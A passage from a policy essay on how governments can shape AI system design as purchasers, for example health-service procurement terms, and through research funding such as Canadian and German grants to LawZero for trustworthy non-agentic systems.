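A government can also steer design as a customer. Curl and Rozenshtein note that companies compete on whatever measures public agencies use to choose what they buy. A health service could buy only software that shows its sources, test it on real prescriptions before paying, and cancel the contract if an update removes that feature. It wouldn't need a definition that fits the whole economy, and it would see the product in daily use. Buying steers design better than a regulatory category when the state is a large buyer, as it is for hospital, school and benefits software, but it has little effect on consumer chatbots. A vendor can also make a special version for the government and leave its other products unchanged, as DJI did for Japan.

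Research funding helps most when the safer design doesn't exist yet. A lighter rule for trustworthy non-agentic systems offers no reward if nobody can build one, whereas the money that Canada and Germany gave LawZero pays for the attempt. Funders can examine the work as it progresses, so researchers have less to gain from a misleading label, though a company may still describe ordinary product development as safety research to get a grant. But funding alone doesn't make customers want the result. If the safer design costs more to run or does less, companies may not sell it unless a purchaser, a liability rule or a lighter category gives them a reason to.
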